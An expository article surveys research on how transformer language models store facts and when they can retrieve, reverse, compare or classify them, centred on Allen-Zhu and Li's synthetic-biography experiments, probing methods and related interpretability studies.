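# Facts That Language Models Store but Cannot Search in Reverse, Compare or Classify

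## What it means for a language model to have a fact

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and afterwards it can state many of the facts in that writing, although nobody entered them into a database. The facts are stored somewhere in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Since 2023, researchers have documented that a model can have a fact, by any reasonable test, and still fail at questions that a person who knew the fact would find trivial.

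The best-known example comes from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked it who Tom Cruise's mother is, and it correctly answered Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked for the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it could not produce Tom Cruise. Over a large set of celebrities, GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent 33% of the time. The researchers treat this result as tentative because they do not know what text GPT-4 was trained on.

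There is no good yes-or-no answer to whether GPT-4 knew who Tom Cruise's mother was, because "know" covers several abilities. These abilities go together in people, but a language model can have some of them without the others.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

The models discussed here are transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that researchers still study, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into four: "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Training runs real text through the model and adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The training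 objective has no separate term for truth or for whether anyone can later retrieve a fact from the model.

Between input and prediction, each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, and this vector passes through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer changes it by addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + MLP update

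Attention updates the hidden state at each position with information from the hidden states of other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a "feed-forward layer") is a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the hidden state at the final position. In GPT-style models, the hidden state at a token can use information from earlier tokens but not later ones. If a text begins with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", anything the model then writes about her must therefore come from its weights.

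Training usually happens in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage on general text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set, often questions with their answers. Experimenters use it to teach a model what a certain kind of question looks like, then test the model with questions about people who did not appear in its training questions.

A fact can also appear in the prompt, the text a user supplies, where attention can read it from a few tokens back. Berglund and colleagues found that models reverse a fact without difficulty when the prompt contains it, so GPT-4's failure with Mary Lee Pfeiffer is hard to attribute to faulty logic. The failure occurs when the model must retrieve the fact from its weights.

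### How a name calls up an attribute

The usual account of that retrieval began with the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that an MLP layer has almost the same algebraic form as a lookup table with soft matching:

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the incoming hidden state, and f is a function that, in the model the researchers studied, sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of K is a key, a pattern that the layer compares with x. The better the match, the more of the corresponding row of V, called the value, the layer adds to its output. To see what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model, found the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns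 in those passages. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. Values in the upper layers tended to favour tokens likely to come next.

A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single value in it, so we shouldn't assume that each fact has its own key and value.

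In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a particular fact enters the computation. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal and gives "Seattle". The second adds noise to the vectors of the name "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one hidden state from the normal run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried something the answer depends on. Over 1,000 statements in the largest GPT-2, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state at the last token of the name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP updates recovered up to 6.6 points, while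 restoring attention updates recovered up to 1.6.

They then rewrote individual facts by changing one MLP matrix, using the model's internal representation of the name as the key. The paper's limitations section reported that each edit worked in only one direction, which is the same puzzle as the Tom Cruise example from a year later. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" did not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so altering both took two edits.

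*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller, step-by-step account. The researchers gave GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and disabled parts of the network to see the effect. They found that the early MLP layers add many kinds of information about the subject to the hidden state at the last token of its name. When they converted that state into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, close to half of the top 50 were associated with the subject. Switching off ten early MLP layers cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

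Meanwhile, the relation, "is owned by", reaches the final position. In the upper layers, attention at the final position then extracts the requested attribute from the name's hidden state. Blocking this attention lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The attention step does more than copy the name's state, since on average the attribute ranked about 1,000th among the tokens in that state and first in the attention update. The experiments used only prompts that the models completed correctly, so the findings describe only successful recall.

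Later work found that successfully editing a fact at a given layer is poor evidence that the fact is stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and compared the results with how well edits worked at each layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

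The importance of MLPs also varies between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that MLPs dominated recall in GPT models and most LLaMA models, as expected, but that in Alibaba's Qwen models, blocking the early attention layers at the name also substantially impaired recall. Their evidence is somewhat mixed, because in a different test on a small Qwen model, disabling the most important MLP layers removed 84% of the measured effect, while disabling the most important attention layers removed only 8%. They attribute the smaller reduction to attention having other routes for the same information.

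*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) presents a more basic challenge to the idea that the MLP stores facts in a lookup table. This key-value reading is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects and found the facts in the learned vectors for the subjects' names. Each vector was roughly a sum of the subject's attributes, and the MLP selected the attribute that matched the relation. They then froze the MLP, invented new facts, and wrote new name vectors to match. Without further training, the MLP retrieved many of the new facts, which a table of the old facts could not have done. Their evidence from five full-sized pretrained models is only correlational. A simple readout can recover attributes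 from the last token of the name, and works best around 50–80% of the way up the network.

So it is unsettled which component supplies the information, and this may differ between model families. In all of these accounts, much of the information gathers at the name, which acts as the cue for recalling the fact.

### Reciting, containing, answering, manipulating

Nobody can be sure what a model has read about real celebrities. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training models from scratch on their biographies. One of these invented people is Anya Briar Forger, born October 2, 1996, in Princeton, New Jersey. Suppose a model has trained on her biography, which begins with her name and then gives her birth date. Saying that the model knows when she was born could mean at least four things.

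A language model may be able to recite a biography it was trained on. Given "Anya Briar Forger was born on", it continues with the date. Its weights must then store the date in some form, but the model might need that exact wording to produce it. For a fact later in the biography, such as her employer, it might need all the preceding sentences.

A language model may contain a fact in a form that a probe can read. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the model's hidden states. If it can pick out "October" from the hidden state at Anya's name, the model has encoded the month before writing anything about her. A fact counts as stored if the model can recite it or a probe can read it. The two tests can give different results, so it matters which one an experiment used.

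A language model may have a fact in the sense that it can answer a plain question about it, such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" A stored fact that the model can produce this way is called extractable. A fair test fine-tunes the model on such questions about other people, then asks about Anya, whose biography it saw in training without any questions about her. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models that reproduced biographies almost perfectly but still failed most questions of this kind.

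The model may also manipulate the fact, which means computing something from it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested questions such as whether Anya was born in an even month (she was, since October is the tenth) and whether her university ranks above that of another invented person, Sabrina. They also tested inverse search, with questions such as who was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton. The biography contains every word needed for that answer, but the name comes before the date there, and the model must go from the date to the name. It also matters whether the model answers directly or first writes out a chain of thought, such as "October", because the month is then a fact in the prompt.

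In these terms, GPT-4 had an extractable fact about Tom Cruise and failed at inverse search.

### What a probe can establish

Of the four tests, the probe is the one that needs most care, because it bypasses the model's own output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, describes the basic idea as training a classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations. The standard choice is a linear probe. For a yes-or-no property it computes

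p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w and b are the numbers that the probe learns, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For a birth month the probe computes twelve such weighted sums, one per month, and the largest wins. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe trains on some of the invented people and then names the right month for others, it cannot have memorised their birthdays, and since Allen-Zhu and Li drew names and dates independently at random, it cannot have guessed the month from the sound of the name. The information must have come from the model.

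*What do your logits know?* (2026) restates the standard caution that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model uses it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, with the model's stated answers on the same task, which was to label each query on three axes describing the capabilities it requires. The probes got all three labels right 94% of the time, and the model did so 68% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the probes, because they had a training set and the model had only four worked examples in its prompt, but that probably doesn't account for the full 26-point difference.

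A second worry is that the probe solves the task itself. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a larger probe may learn the task, so its high score would reveal little about the model. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) adds that a powerful probe can fit a mapping that the model never carries out. Researchers therefore keep probes simple. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses linear probes on the grounds that they are simple enough to read a state without learning the task.

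Even a linear probe's success on a manipulation question does not show that the model has done the manipulation. Suppose the hidden state at Anya's name has a separate direction for each of the twelve months. A linear probe for "even month" then only has to add up the six directions for even-numbered months, so it will succeed whether or not the model has worked out that October is even.

A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is absent from the model. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf of how models pick up tasks from examples in the prompt. In only 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, vectors taken from inside the model steered its output even though three different decoding methods, including a two-layer probe, could not read the answer.

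Allen-Zhu and Li call the probes they ran on their biographies "nearly linear". They freeze the transformer's layers and train a linear classifier on top, along with a small correction to the input vectors to allow for the change of task.

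## Where synthetic biographies are stored and when they can be extracted

If a commercial chatbot correctly answers "What is Abraham Lincoln's birthday?", it may have extracted the date from biographies of Lincoln, or its training data may have included that exact question and its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that deleting the question and retraining the model would not show which explanation is right, because the web could still contain the question in French, in broken English or in slightly different wording.

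### The bioS data

Allen-Zhu and Li's bioS dataset describes 100,000 invented people. A program gives each person a unique full name, built from pools of 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 last names. It then picks a birth date, a birth city (out of 200), a university (out of 300), a major (out of 100) and an employer (out of 263), independently and at random. The sixth attribute, the city where the person works, depends on the employer, so everyone at Meta works in Menlo Park.

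The program writes one sentence per attribute, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. For example, the sentence for a birth date might say that a person "was born on" that date or "came into this world on" it. In the basic version, each person has one biography, and the attributes always come in the same order: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer, work city. The full name appears only once, at the start, and later sentences refer to Anya Briar Forger, for example, as "she".

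Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters only on these biographies, for about 540 passes through the data. They then fine-tuned it on plain questions about half of the people, six questions each, and tested it on the same questions about the other half. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

The model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies more than 99% of the time, and after fine-tuning it answered questions about the people in the fine-tuning set almost perfectly. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the held-out people. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, the one attribute that always comes straight after the name. Accuracy on birth dates was 33%.

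Size does not explain the failure. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes, failed in the same way. Fine-tuning also does not seem to have erased the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to some of them, and accuracy on the held-out people improved only slightly.

With the same facts and the same model, accuracy on the held-out people rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. Allen-Zhu and Li call this rewriting knowledge augmentation, and they recommend it for rare but important material in real pretraining data. The model that does the rewriting doesn't need to have stored the facts, since they are in the text it rewrites.

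### What the employer is keyed to

To see why variety helps, Allen-Zhu and Li use a position-based probe to find where in a biography each attribute becomes readable inside the model. They feed a biography into the pretrained model and pick six positions, each the token just before an attribute. In Anya's basic biography, the first position is the "on" of "was born on", and the fifth is the "at" before "Meta Platforms". At each position, they train a linear classifier on the last layer's hidden state to predict the attributes still to come, or at least the first token of each.

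The network's layers stay frozen, and the probe adds a rank-2 correction to the input vectors (the embeddings). The correction can shift each token's vector by a different amount, but only along two directions that all tokens share. It has about 100,000 adjustable numbers, while the embedding table has more than 38 million.

In the model that saw one fixed-order biography per person, the probe predicted the employer with 1.2% accuracy just before the birth city, 1.3% just before the university and 2.4% just before the major. Always guessing the most common employer would be right about 1.5% of the time. At the token before the employer, accuracy was 99.5%. So after the model has processed Anya's name, birth date, birth city and university, there is still almost no readable sign that her employer is Meta.

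Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that this model has tied the employer to the attributes before it. In effect, it has learned that the person born on October 2, 1996, who went to MIT, works at Meta. This works for predicting the training text, because birth date and birth city have about 13 million possible combinations, enough to single out nearly everyone in a population of 100,000. But a question about Anya's employer gives only her name, so it lacks the attributes the model needs to retrieve "Meta Platforms".

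In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person, the probe identifies the employer 99.9% of the time at the first position, before the text has given any attribute. The name is the cue here because it always comes before the employer, while shuffling puts other attributes, such as the birth date, sometimes before the employer and sometimes after.

The intermediate datasets help to separate the effects of wording and order:

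| Biographies per person | Correct answers about held-out people | Employer readable at the first position |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 9.7% | about 2% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% | 21.4% |
| Same sentences in five random orders | 70% | 97.0% |
| Five rewordings, fixed order | 41% | 5.5% |
| Five rewordings, random orders | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The 21.4% in the second row is inflated because the employer comes first in about a sixth of those biographies. In these, the first position is also the one just before the employer, where even the basic model succeeds. Shuffling a single biography once therefore does little to tie the employer to the name, and it makes the answers slightly worse.

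Rewording without shuffling raises the share of correct answers to 41%, but a probe at the first position still scores only 5.5% on the employer. When the five fixed-order rewordings also repeat the full name in every sentence, the probe's score rises to 98.1%. Varied wording alone is therefore not enough to tie the name to an attribute that appears late in the biography. The training text also has to make the name a convenient cue for the attribute, either by shuffling what comes between them or by putting the name close to the attribute.

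### Probing the name alone

Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that even the first position in their position-based probe comes after a few words of the biography, such as "was born on", which might help the model retrieve the fact. Their query-based probe removes those words and uses only the person's full name, between a start token and an end token, as input. They again freeze the network's layers, then train a linear classifier to predict an attribute from the last layer's hidden state at the end token. Because a bare name looks quite unlike the biographies, they allow a larger, rank-16 change to the embeddings.

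Across the differently augmented datasets, this probe's accuracy closely follows the fine-tuned model's accuracy on questions about held-out people. Fine-tuning can teach the model to state an attribute when a linear classifier can get it from the name, but none of the fine-tuning settings that Allen-Zhu and Li tried worked when the classifier failed.

### An attribute keyed to another attribute

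The work city shows that a fact can have the wrong cue even when the training text is quite varied. Models in the bioS experiments answered worst on this attribute, though in principle it should be the easiest, because a model that has the employer needs only a list of 263 headquarters to find the city.

In the model trained on five fixed-order rewordings with the full name in every sentence, the probe at the first position recovers the employer for 98.1% of people and the work city for 58.8%. The figure for the work city is 72.0% just before the employer appears and 99.9% once the text has stated the employer. The model has linked the city to the company, but to make full use of that link it seems to need the company's name in the text, even when the company is already readable from its hidden state.

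Allen-Zhu and Li tested this kind of dependence with another version of the data, with sentences in three pairs. The order of the pairs varied, but the birth date always preceded the birth city, the university always preceded the major, and the employer always preceded the work city. In each pair, the second attribute was much easier to read once the first had appeared. Giving each person more biographies reduced this dependence but did not remove it. The classification experiments address the separate question of whether a model can work out a new property from a fact it has tied to the name.

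### How far "stored on the name" goes

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that augmentation makes the model store a person's attributes on the person's name, but the probes support a somewhat narrower claim.

The probe's changes to the embeddings don't seem to explain its success. They can't supply the facts themselves, since the probe has to predict the attributes of people outside its training set. Larger changes also made little difference to the scores. And the same probe, allowed the same changes, fails on the model trained on unvaried biographies, so there must be a real difference between the two models.

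But the changes to the embeddings could still act as a hint, because each attribute has its own probe with its own changes. The changes for the employer might make the frozen network process a name roughly as it would process the name followed by "works at". A high score would then show that the name plus a hint about the relation is enough to retrieve the employer, not that the hidden state the unmodified network computes for the name already contains the employer.

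An experiment without such adjustments suggests that the relation does matter. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three existing models (2.8 to 4 billion parameters) on biographies of 10,000 invented people, with the attributes always in the same order. They then froze the models and trained classifiers on the final layer, varying how much of the biography the model received. The classifiers did far better when the input included the words for the relation, such as "was involved in work as", than when it left them out, even if it still contained the name and all the earlier attributes.

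Zhang and colleagues also tested the claim that training on unvaried biographies ties a fact to the text before it. In the bioS data, the position just before the employer differs from earlier positions in two ways: the model has seen more attributes, and it has seen the words that introduce the employer. The position-based probe cannot show which of these makes the employer readable. Zhang and colleagues gave the model only the name and the relation, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy on the full preceding text. For a person's job, a model trained first on biographies and then on questions kept 47.8% of its full-text accuracy, while a model trained on both together kept 81.6%. The first model therefore depended heavily on the earlier sentences, as Allen-Zhu and Li had inferred, though it could still make some use of the name and relation alone.

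Both of Allen-Zhu and Li's probes, and Zhang and colleagues' classifiers, read the hidden state at the last layer, which the model uses to predict the next token. After a bare name, the next token is more likely to be a verb than an employer, so an attribute could be present at the name in a middle layer and have faded by the last one. This would fit earlier evidence from Geva and colleagues that early MLP layers add information about a subject at its name and attention collects it later. Results from the last layer can show that the name works as a cue, but not where in the network the cue takes effect.

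Real facts in ordinary models give better evidence about the name itself. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied 11 open models and 70 relations, such as the one between a place and its continent. They left the models unmodified, chose the best layer for each relation by cross-validation, and used a probe to read the hidden state at the last token of the subject. In "Paris is located in", the probe reads the hidden state at "Paris", before the model has processed the words for the relation.

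They then gave each answer an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned the model on many places paired with their labels, such as "Paris" with "crab", without mentioning continents, and tested whether it gave "crab" for Munich. Within each model, the better the probe had read a relation beforehand, the better that relation transferred to new subjects, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. The model's accuracy at recalling the original fact was a weaker predictor, at 0.63 to 0.74, and much of that correlation came from its overlap with the probe's score.

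When a fine-tuned model gave a wrong label, that label corresponded to one of the probe's top three answers more often than to one of the pretrained model's top three. This evidence is correlational, and it concerns learning a new relation rather than answering a plain question. Still, Mehri and Schütze show that a probe at the name measures something that matters for later learning, even in models not trained on synthetic biographies. They also show that the probe's results vary a lot between relations, and that some facts a model recalls well are hard to read linearly at the name.

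So "stored on the name" is best taken to mean that the name, usually with some indication of the relation, is enough to retrieve the fact. The bioS probes cannot show the stronger claim that every attribute is present in the name's hidden state.

### Can later training repair the cue?

Allen-Zhu and Li write that a model which has memorized text word for word "may never be fine-tuned to extract knowledge". A much smaller experiment in *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) gives this some support. They trained four-layer transformers on 100 arbitrary pairs of tokens, used as stand-ins for facts and embedded in sequences from ten templates. They varied how many templates each pair appeared in while keeping the total number of appearances roughly constant.

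When a pair appeared in only one or two templates, the model recalled it almost perfectly in those templates. In the others it usually failed, and more training did not help, except where the pair always occupied the same two positions in the sequence. Behnia and colleagues then froze the network and retrained only its output layer on varied data, which barely improved recall. Recall recovered only when they used a well-trained model's output layer together with its embeddings or attention patterns. If bioS models fail for the same reason, teaching them a question format comes too late, because they lack the features the format would need.

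However, *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) provides a clear counterexample to the general claim. Wu, Das and colleagues had a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters memorize 100 invented facts for each of five relations, with each fact written as a name, a meaningless marker and the answer. After 20 passes, the model correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions about the facts. They then fine-tuned it for a single pass on 50 of the facts for each relation, using one natural wording. Accuracy on the remaining facts rose to 76%. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, also improved substantially.

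The facts became extractable even though the learning was almost purely rote. This is probably because the answer came directly after the name and the marker, so the model had no birth date or university to use as a cue instead. These models had also already learned from ordinary text how questions work, while the bioS models had seen only biographies. Verbatim memorization therefore doesn't seem to prevent extraction by itself, and the cues the model had when it memorized the answer matter more.

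*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) mathematically analyzes a simplified model in which each training sentence contains a subject, a phrase for the relation and an answer. The network stores the answer partly under the phrase, so a person's birthplace might be stored under "was born in" or "hails from". Fine-tuning on a question about one person makes the question format activate whichever phrases that person's fact was stored under. The model can then also retrieve other people's facts stored under those phrases.

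Fine-tuning therefore has to cover the phrases rather than the people. Let |R| be the number of phrases in use, K the number of phrases per fact, and N the number of facts in the fine-tuning set. Extraction succeeds when N × K is large enough compared with |R|. When N × K is only of the same order as |R|, the model can still store some facts that cannot be extracted.

Read literally, this condition is easy to meet in the basic bioS data. There are about 50 templates for each attribute and 50,000 people in the fine-tuning set, so even with one phrase per person, fine-tuning covers each template about a thousand times. The theory would therefore predict success, but the model answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Unlike the bioS biographies, the sentences that Xu and Chen analyze have no other attributes between the subject and the answer. This again suggests that the preceding attributes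 are the main cause of the failure. However, accuracy was only 33% for birth dates, which have no attribute before them, which suggests that there are other causes too.

### Mixed training and the celebrity effect

Allen-Zhu and Li also made facts extractable without rewriting the biographies. They used mixed training, in which the model sees questions and biographies together from the start. A model trained this way on all the basic, unvaried biographies and the questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half.

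The model learned in an odd order. Its accuracy rose first on the questions in the training set, and then on the biographies of the people those questions were about. It caught up later on the biographies of the held-out people, and after that on the questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who studies to pass the test. The model seems to have learned facts first from questions, where the name is nearly the only cue, and then fitted the biographies to that pattern. Questions made up 80% of the training text, and a higher share of questions gave better results.

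Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in their three larger models. Mixed training scored more than 38 percentage points higher than two-stage training on held-out people, although both methods stored the biographies. The hidden states that the model computes from a biography and from the matching question were much more alike after mixed training. For a person's job, 76% of cases passed the similarity threshold that separated successful from failed recall after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training.

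Mixing biographies and questions in training may have a drawback, though. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, compared a model trained jointly on both formats with a control that used a separate vocabulary for each, which hid any shared words from the model. The jointly trained model did worse than the control. They conclude that the two versions of the same facts competed for the model's limited capacity instead of sharing it.

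In the bioS experiments, adding varied biographies of some people made facts about other people easier to extract, even though the other people's biographies stayed the same. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 invented people, the "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original people, the "minority", had one biography each, in a random order. The researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about celebrities only. Including the celebrities in pretraining raised accuracy on the minority from 4.4% to 86.8%. In a more natural version of the data, with biographies written by Meta's Llama model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

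Both probes indicate that the minority's attributes had become more closely tied to their names. The model learns from the celebrities' biographies to use names as cues and does the same for people described only once in its training data, so the cue for a fact depends partly on text that doesn't state that fact. The benefit is specific to similar text. Replacing the celebrities' biographies with a large collection of Wikipedia articles and books did not solve the problem, and the effect was weaker when the minority's biographies kept a fixed sentence order and the celebrities' did not.

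This may partly explain why commercial models can answer questions about obscure people. The web has many varied accounts of well-known people, and training on these could teach a model how to store facts about obscure people too.

### How the name becomes the cue during training

The probing results are for models at the end of pretraining. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked learning from the start of pretraining, using an eight-layer model and a variant of the bioS data. They wrote 25 templates for each attribute, put the full name in every sentence, shuffled the sentences and generated a new biography each time a person came up. For each person, they held out five templates per attribute from training and measured how well the model predicted the attributes in sentences that used those templates. This test is quicker than fine-tuning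 the model to answer questions, but it is only a proxy for that.

Learning went through three phases. The model soon learned which values each attribute can take and how common they are, so it would predict some city after "is a native of". Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible from these statistics alone, without information about any individual. After this plateau, it began to learn facts about particular people. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data.

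During the plateau, the model gradually attended more to the name when it was about to predict an attribute. Zucchet and colleagues argue that the model can't learn individual facts efficiently until this attention has developed. If the model predicts the wrong birth city, training has to correct what the model computes at the name, but without attention to the name, the correction spreads over irrelevant words.

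They tested this by saving a model's attention patterns at various stages of training and imposing them on a new model as it trained. The new model had no plateau when given patterns from after the first model's plateau. Patterns from very early in training made it learn more slowly than those of an untrained network did. At that early stage, the model attends mostly to the words that identify the type of attribute and little to the name.

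This also offers a partial explanation of the celebrity effect. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau was shorter, presumably because the model could build the connection from a few people who appeared often and then use it for everyone. Training on a small group first and then on the whole population worked even better and left the model with more facts at the end. The explanation is only partial because Zucchet and colleagues never repeated a biography, whereas each person in Allen-Zhu and Li's minority had only one.

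When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on biographies of new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped only partly. Yet the attention patterns that the model used to get from a name to an attribute hardly changed. A small network with no attention layers showed the same kind of forgetting, which suggests that the new facts were overwriting old ones in the MLP layers. Fine-tuning on a subset of the people the model already knew did not cause this damage, which is another reason to doubt that the original bioS model had forgotten the people it could not answer questions about.

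## Classifying and comparing stored facts in a direct answer

In Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li tested the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person with questions whose answers follow from the biographical facts, such as whether a person's birth month is even. The model gives the correct birth date for nearly 100% of held-out people and the correct major for 98%, so missing knowledge can't explain most of its errors on these questions.

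### Part of a fact, and two facts in the wrong order

Some of the questions ask for only part of a fact that the model can state in full. A model may correctly give Anya Briar Forger's birth date as October 2, 1996, but get her birth year wrong when asked for the year alone. The model also has trouble with the day of the month, which it gives correctly for only 82.3% of held-out people.

Dates in the biographies always appear as month, day, year. Shuffling the sentences doesn't change the order within a date, so in training the year always came after the month and day. The model seems to have tied the year to the month and day, much as it tied the employer to everything that came before it in the unshuffled biographies. This is an inference, but it fits the model's behavior, since the model produces the year without difficulty once it has written "October 2".

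Order also matters when a question asks for two facts at once. A model trained on biographies that always name the employer before the work city can learn to answer "Which company and where did Anya work?" almost perfectly, but its accuracy falls sharply if it has to give the city first. A model trained on biographies with the facts in shuffled order handles both orders. Allen-Zhu and Li treat these results as preliminary evidence that a model often has to write one fact before it can use that fact to retrieve another.

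### Parity, remainders and rankings

The questions in the main experiments have answers that the biographies never state. Allen-Zhu and Li asked whether a person's birth month is even-numbered, whether it comes later in the year than another person's, and what the difference between the two months is. For majors, they gave each of the 100 majors a different made-up "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, such as 28 for Communications and 99 for Music. They asked for the remainder when a major's score is divided by 5, the luckier of two people's majors, and the difference between the two scores.

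They fine-tuned the model on such questions about up to 50,000 people and tested it on the other 50,000. The model had to learn from the fine-tuning questions which months are even and which majors are lucky, because the biographies don't contain this information. In one version of the training, half of the questions had the relevant fact written out as a hint before the answer, as in "October. Yes." Special tokens indicated whether the model should write the hint first or answer directly.

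These are the results for held-out people after fine-tuning on 50,000 people:

| Question | Guessing | Direct answer, trained without hints | Direct answer, trained with hints | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Is A's birth month later than B's? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| A's birth month minus B's | 8.3% | 67.2% | 63.0% | 95.4% |
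| Major's score modulo 5 | 20.0% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 99.3% |
| Is A's major luckier than B's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| A's score minus B's | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

The model does learn parity, but very slowly. It scored 60.4% after training on 2,500 people, 75.9% after 10,000 and 95.3% after 50,000. The task only requires sorting twelve months into two groups, so a few dozen examples should be enough for any learner with access to the month. With majors, the model was still not far above guessing after training on 50,000 people.

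Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the experiment with a model about 5.5 times as large, five million invented people and far more varied biographies. After fine-tuning on 2.5 million people, the model picked the luckier of two majors 69.7% of the time. They describe this as barely better than guessing, which seems too harsh, though the result is weak for so much training. The larger model still gave the correct difference between two scores only 1.2% of the time.

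### What changes when the model writes the fact

When the model writes the fact first, nearly all of its remaining errors come from writing the wrong fact. After training on 10,000 people, it wrote the correct month in 91.0% of parity questions. If it always judged a correct month correctly and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be

91.0% + 9.0% × 50% = 95.5%

and the observed figure was 94.2%. Subtracting two birth months takes two correct hints. Each was right 78.1% of the time, so both should be right in about 61.0% of cases, and lucky guesses bring the expected accuracy to 64.2%. The observed figure was 61.5%.

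The same calculation doesn't predict the model's accuracy at finding the difference between two majors' scores. After training on 10,000 people, the model wrote 82.5% of the majors correctly, so it should have answered about 68% of the questions correctly, but it answered only 21.6%. Apparently it hadn't yet learned the arithmetic for the 10,000 possible pairs of majors, even when it had both majors written out. By 50,000 people, it had learned to do this. Hints therefore don't make every task easy, but they help distinguish trouble retrieving a fact from trouble learning what to do with it.

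Training with hints does little for direct answers. On parity it adds a few points (from 75.9% to 80.3% with 10,000 people), and on subtracting months it makes the model slightly worse. This is likely because the hinted examples teach two separate skills, producing "October" from Anya's name and producing "Yes" when "October" has just appeared in the text. To answer directly, the model must go from a month it has retrieved internally to "Yes", which neither skill teaches it to do.

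This explanation is an inference from the results, but *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) proposes something similar for questions that chain two facts. On that hypothesis, a model retrieves a fact in a form suited to output as the next word, which may not work as input to another lookup. Writing the word down would put it in a usable form, because the model then processes it like any other word in the text.

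Fine-tuning a model beforehand to state the fact doesn't help much either. When Allen-Zhu and Li started with a model already fine-tuned on questions such as "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?", it scored 96.3% on parity and 53.6% on ranking majors, compared with 95.3% and 53.9% without that step.

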